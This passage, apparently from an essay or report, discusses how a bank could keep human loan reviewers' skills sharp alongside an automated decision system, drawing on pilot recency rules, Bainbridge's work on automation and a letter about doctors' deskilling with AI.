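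For skills, the interval has to be based on evidence about how quickly people forget them. Casner and colleagues report that US rules let pilots who fly alone and by sight go almost two years without flying, but allow only six months for those who rely on instruments, which demands more of the skills that fade quickly. No comparable evidence exists for people who review loan decisions, so the bank would have to measure how its own reviewers' skills change over time.

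Regular practice could also help reviewers keep their skills. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or using a simulator if that was impossible. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. They don't consider every loss of skill harmful, since doctors who spend less effort on spotting growths may spend more on deciding what to do about them. But a reviewer can't rely on the system to catch its own mistakes, because catching them is her job.

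Bainbridge warned against keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because the operators would stop trusting it. Seeded errors carry some of this risk unless the bank tells reviewers afterward which errors it planted. The bank can avoid this problem by having the reviewer decide some real applications before the system does. If she did this for one file in ten, she would make about a thousand loan decisions a year herself, and the bank could compare them with the system's decisions on the same files.
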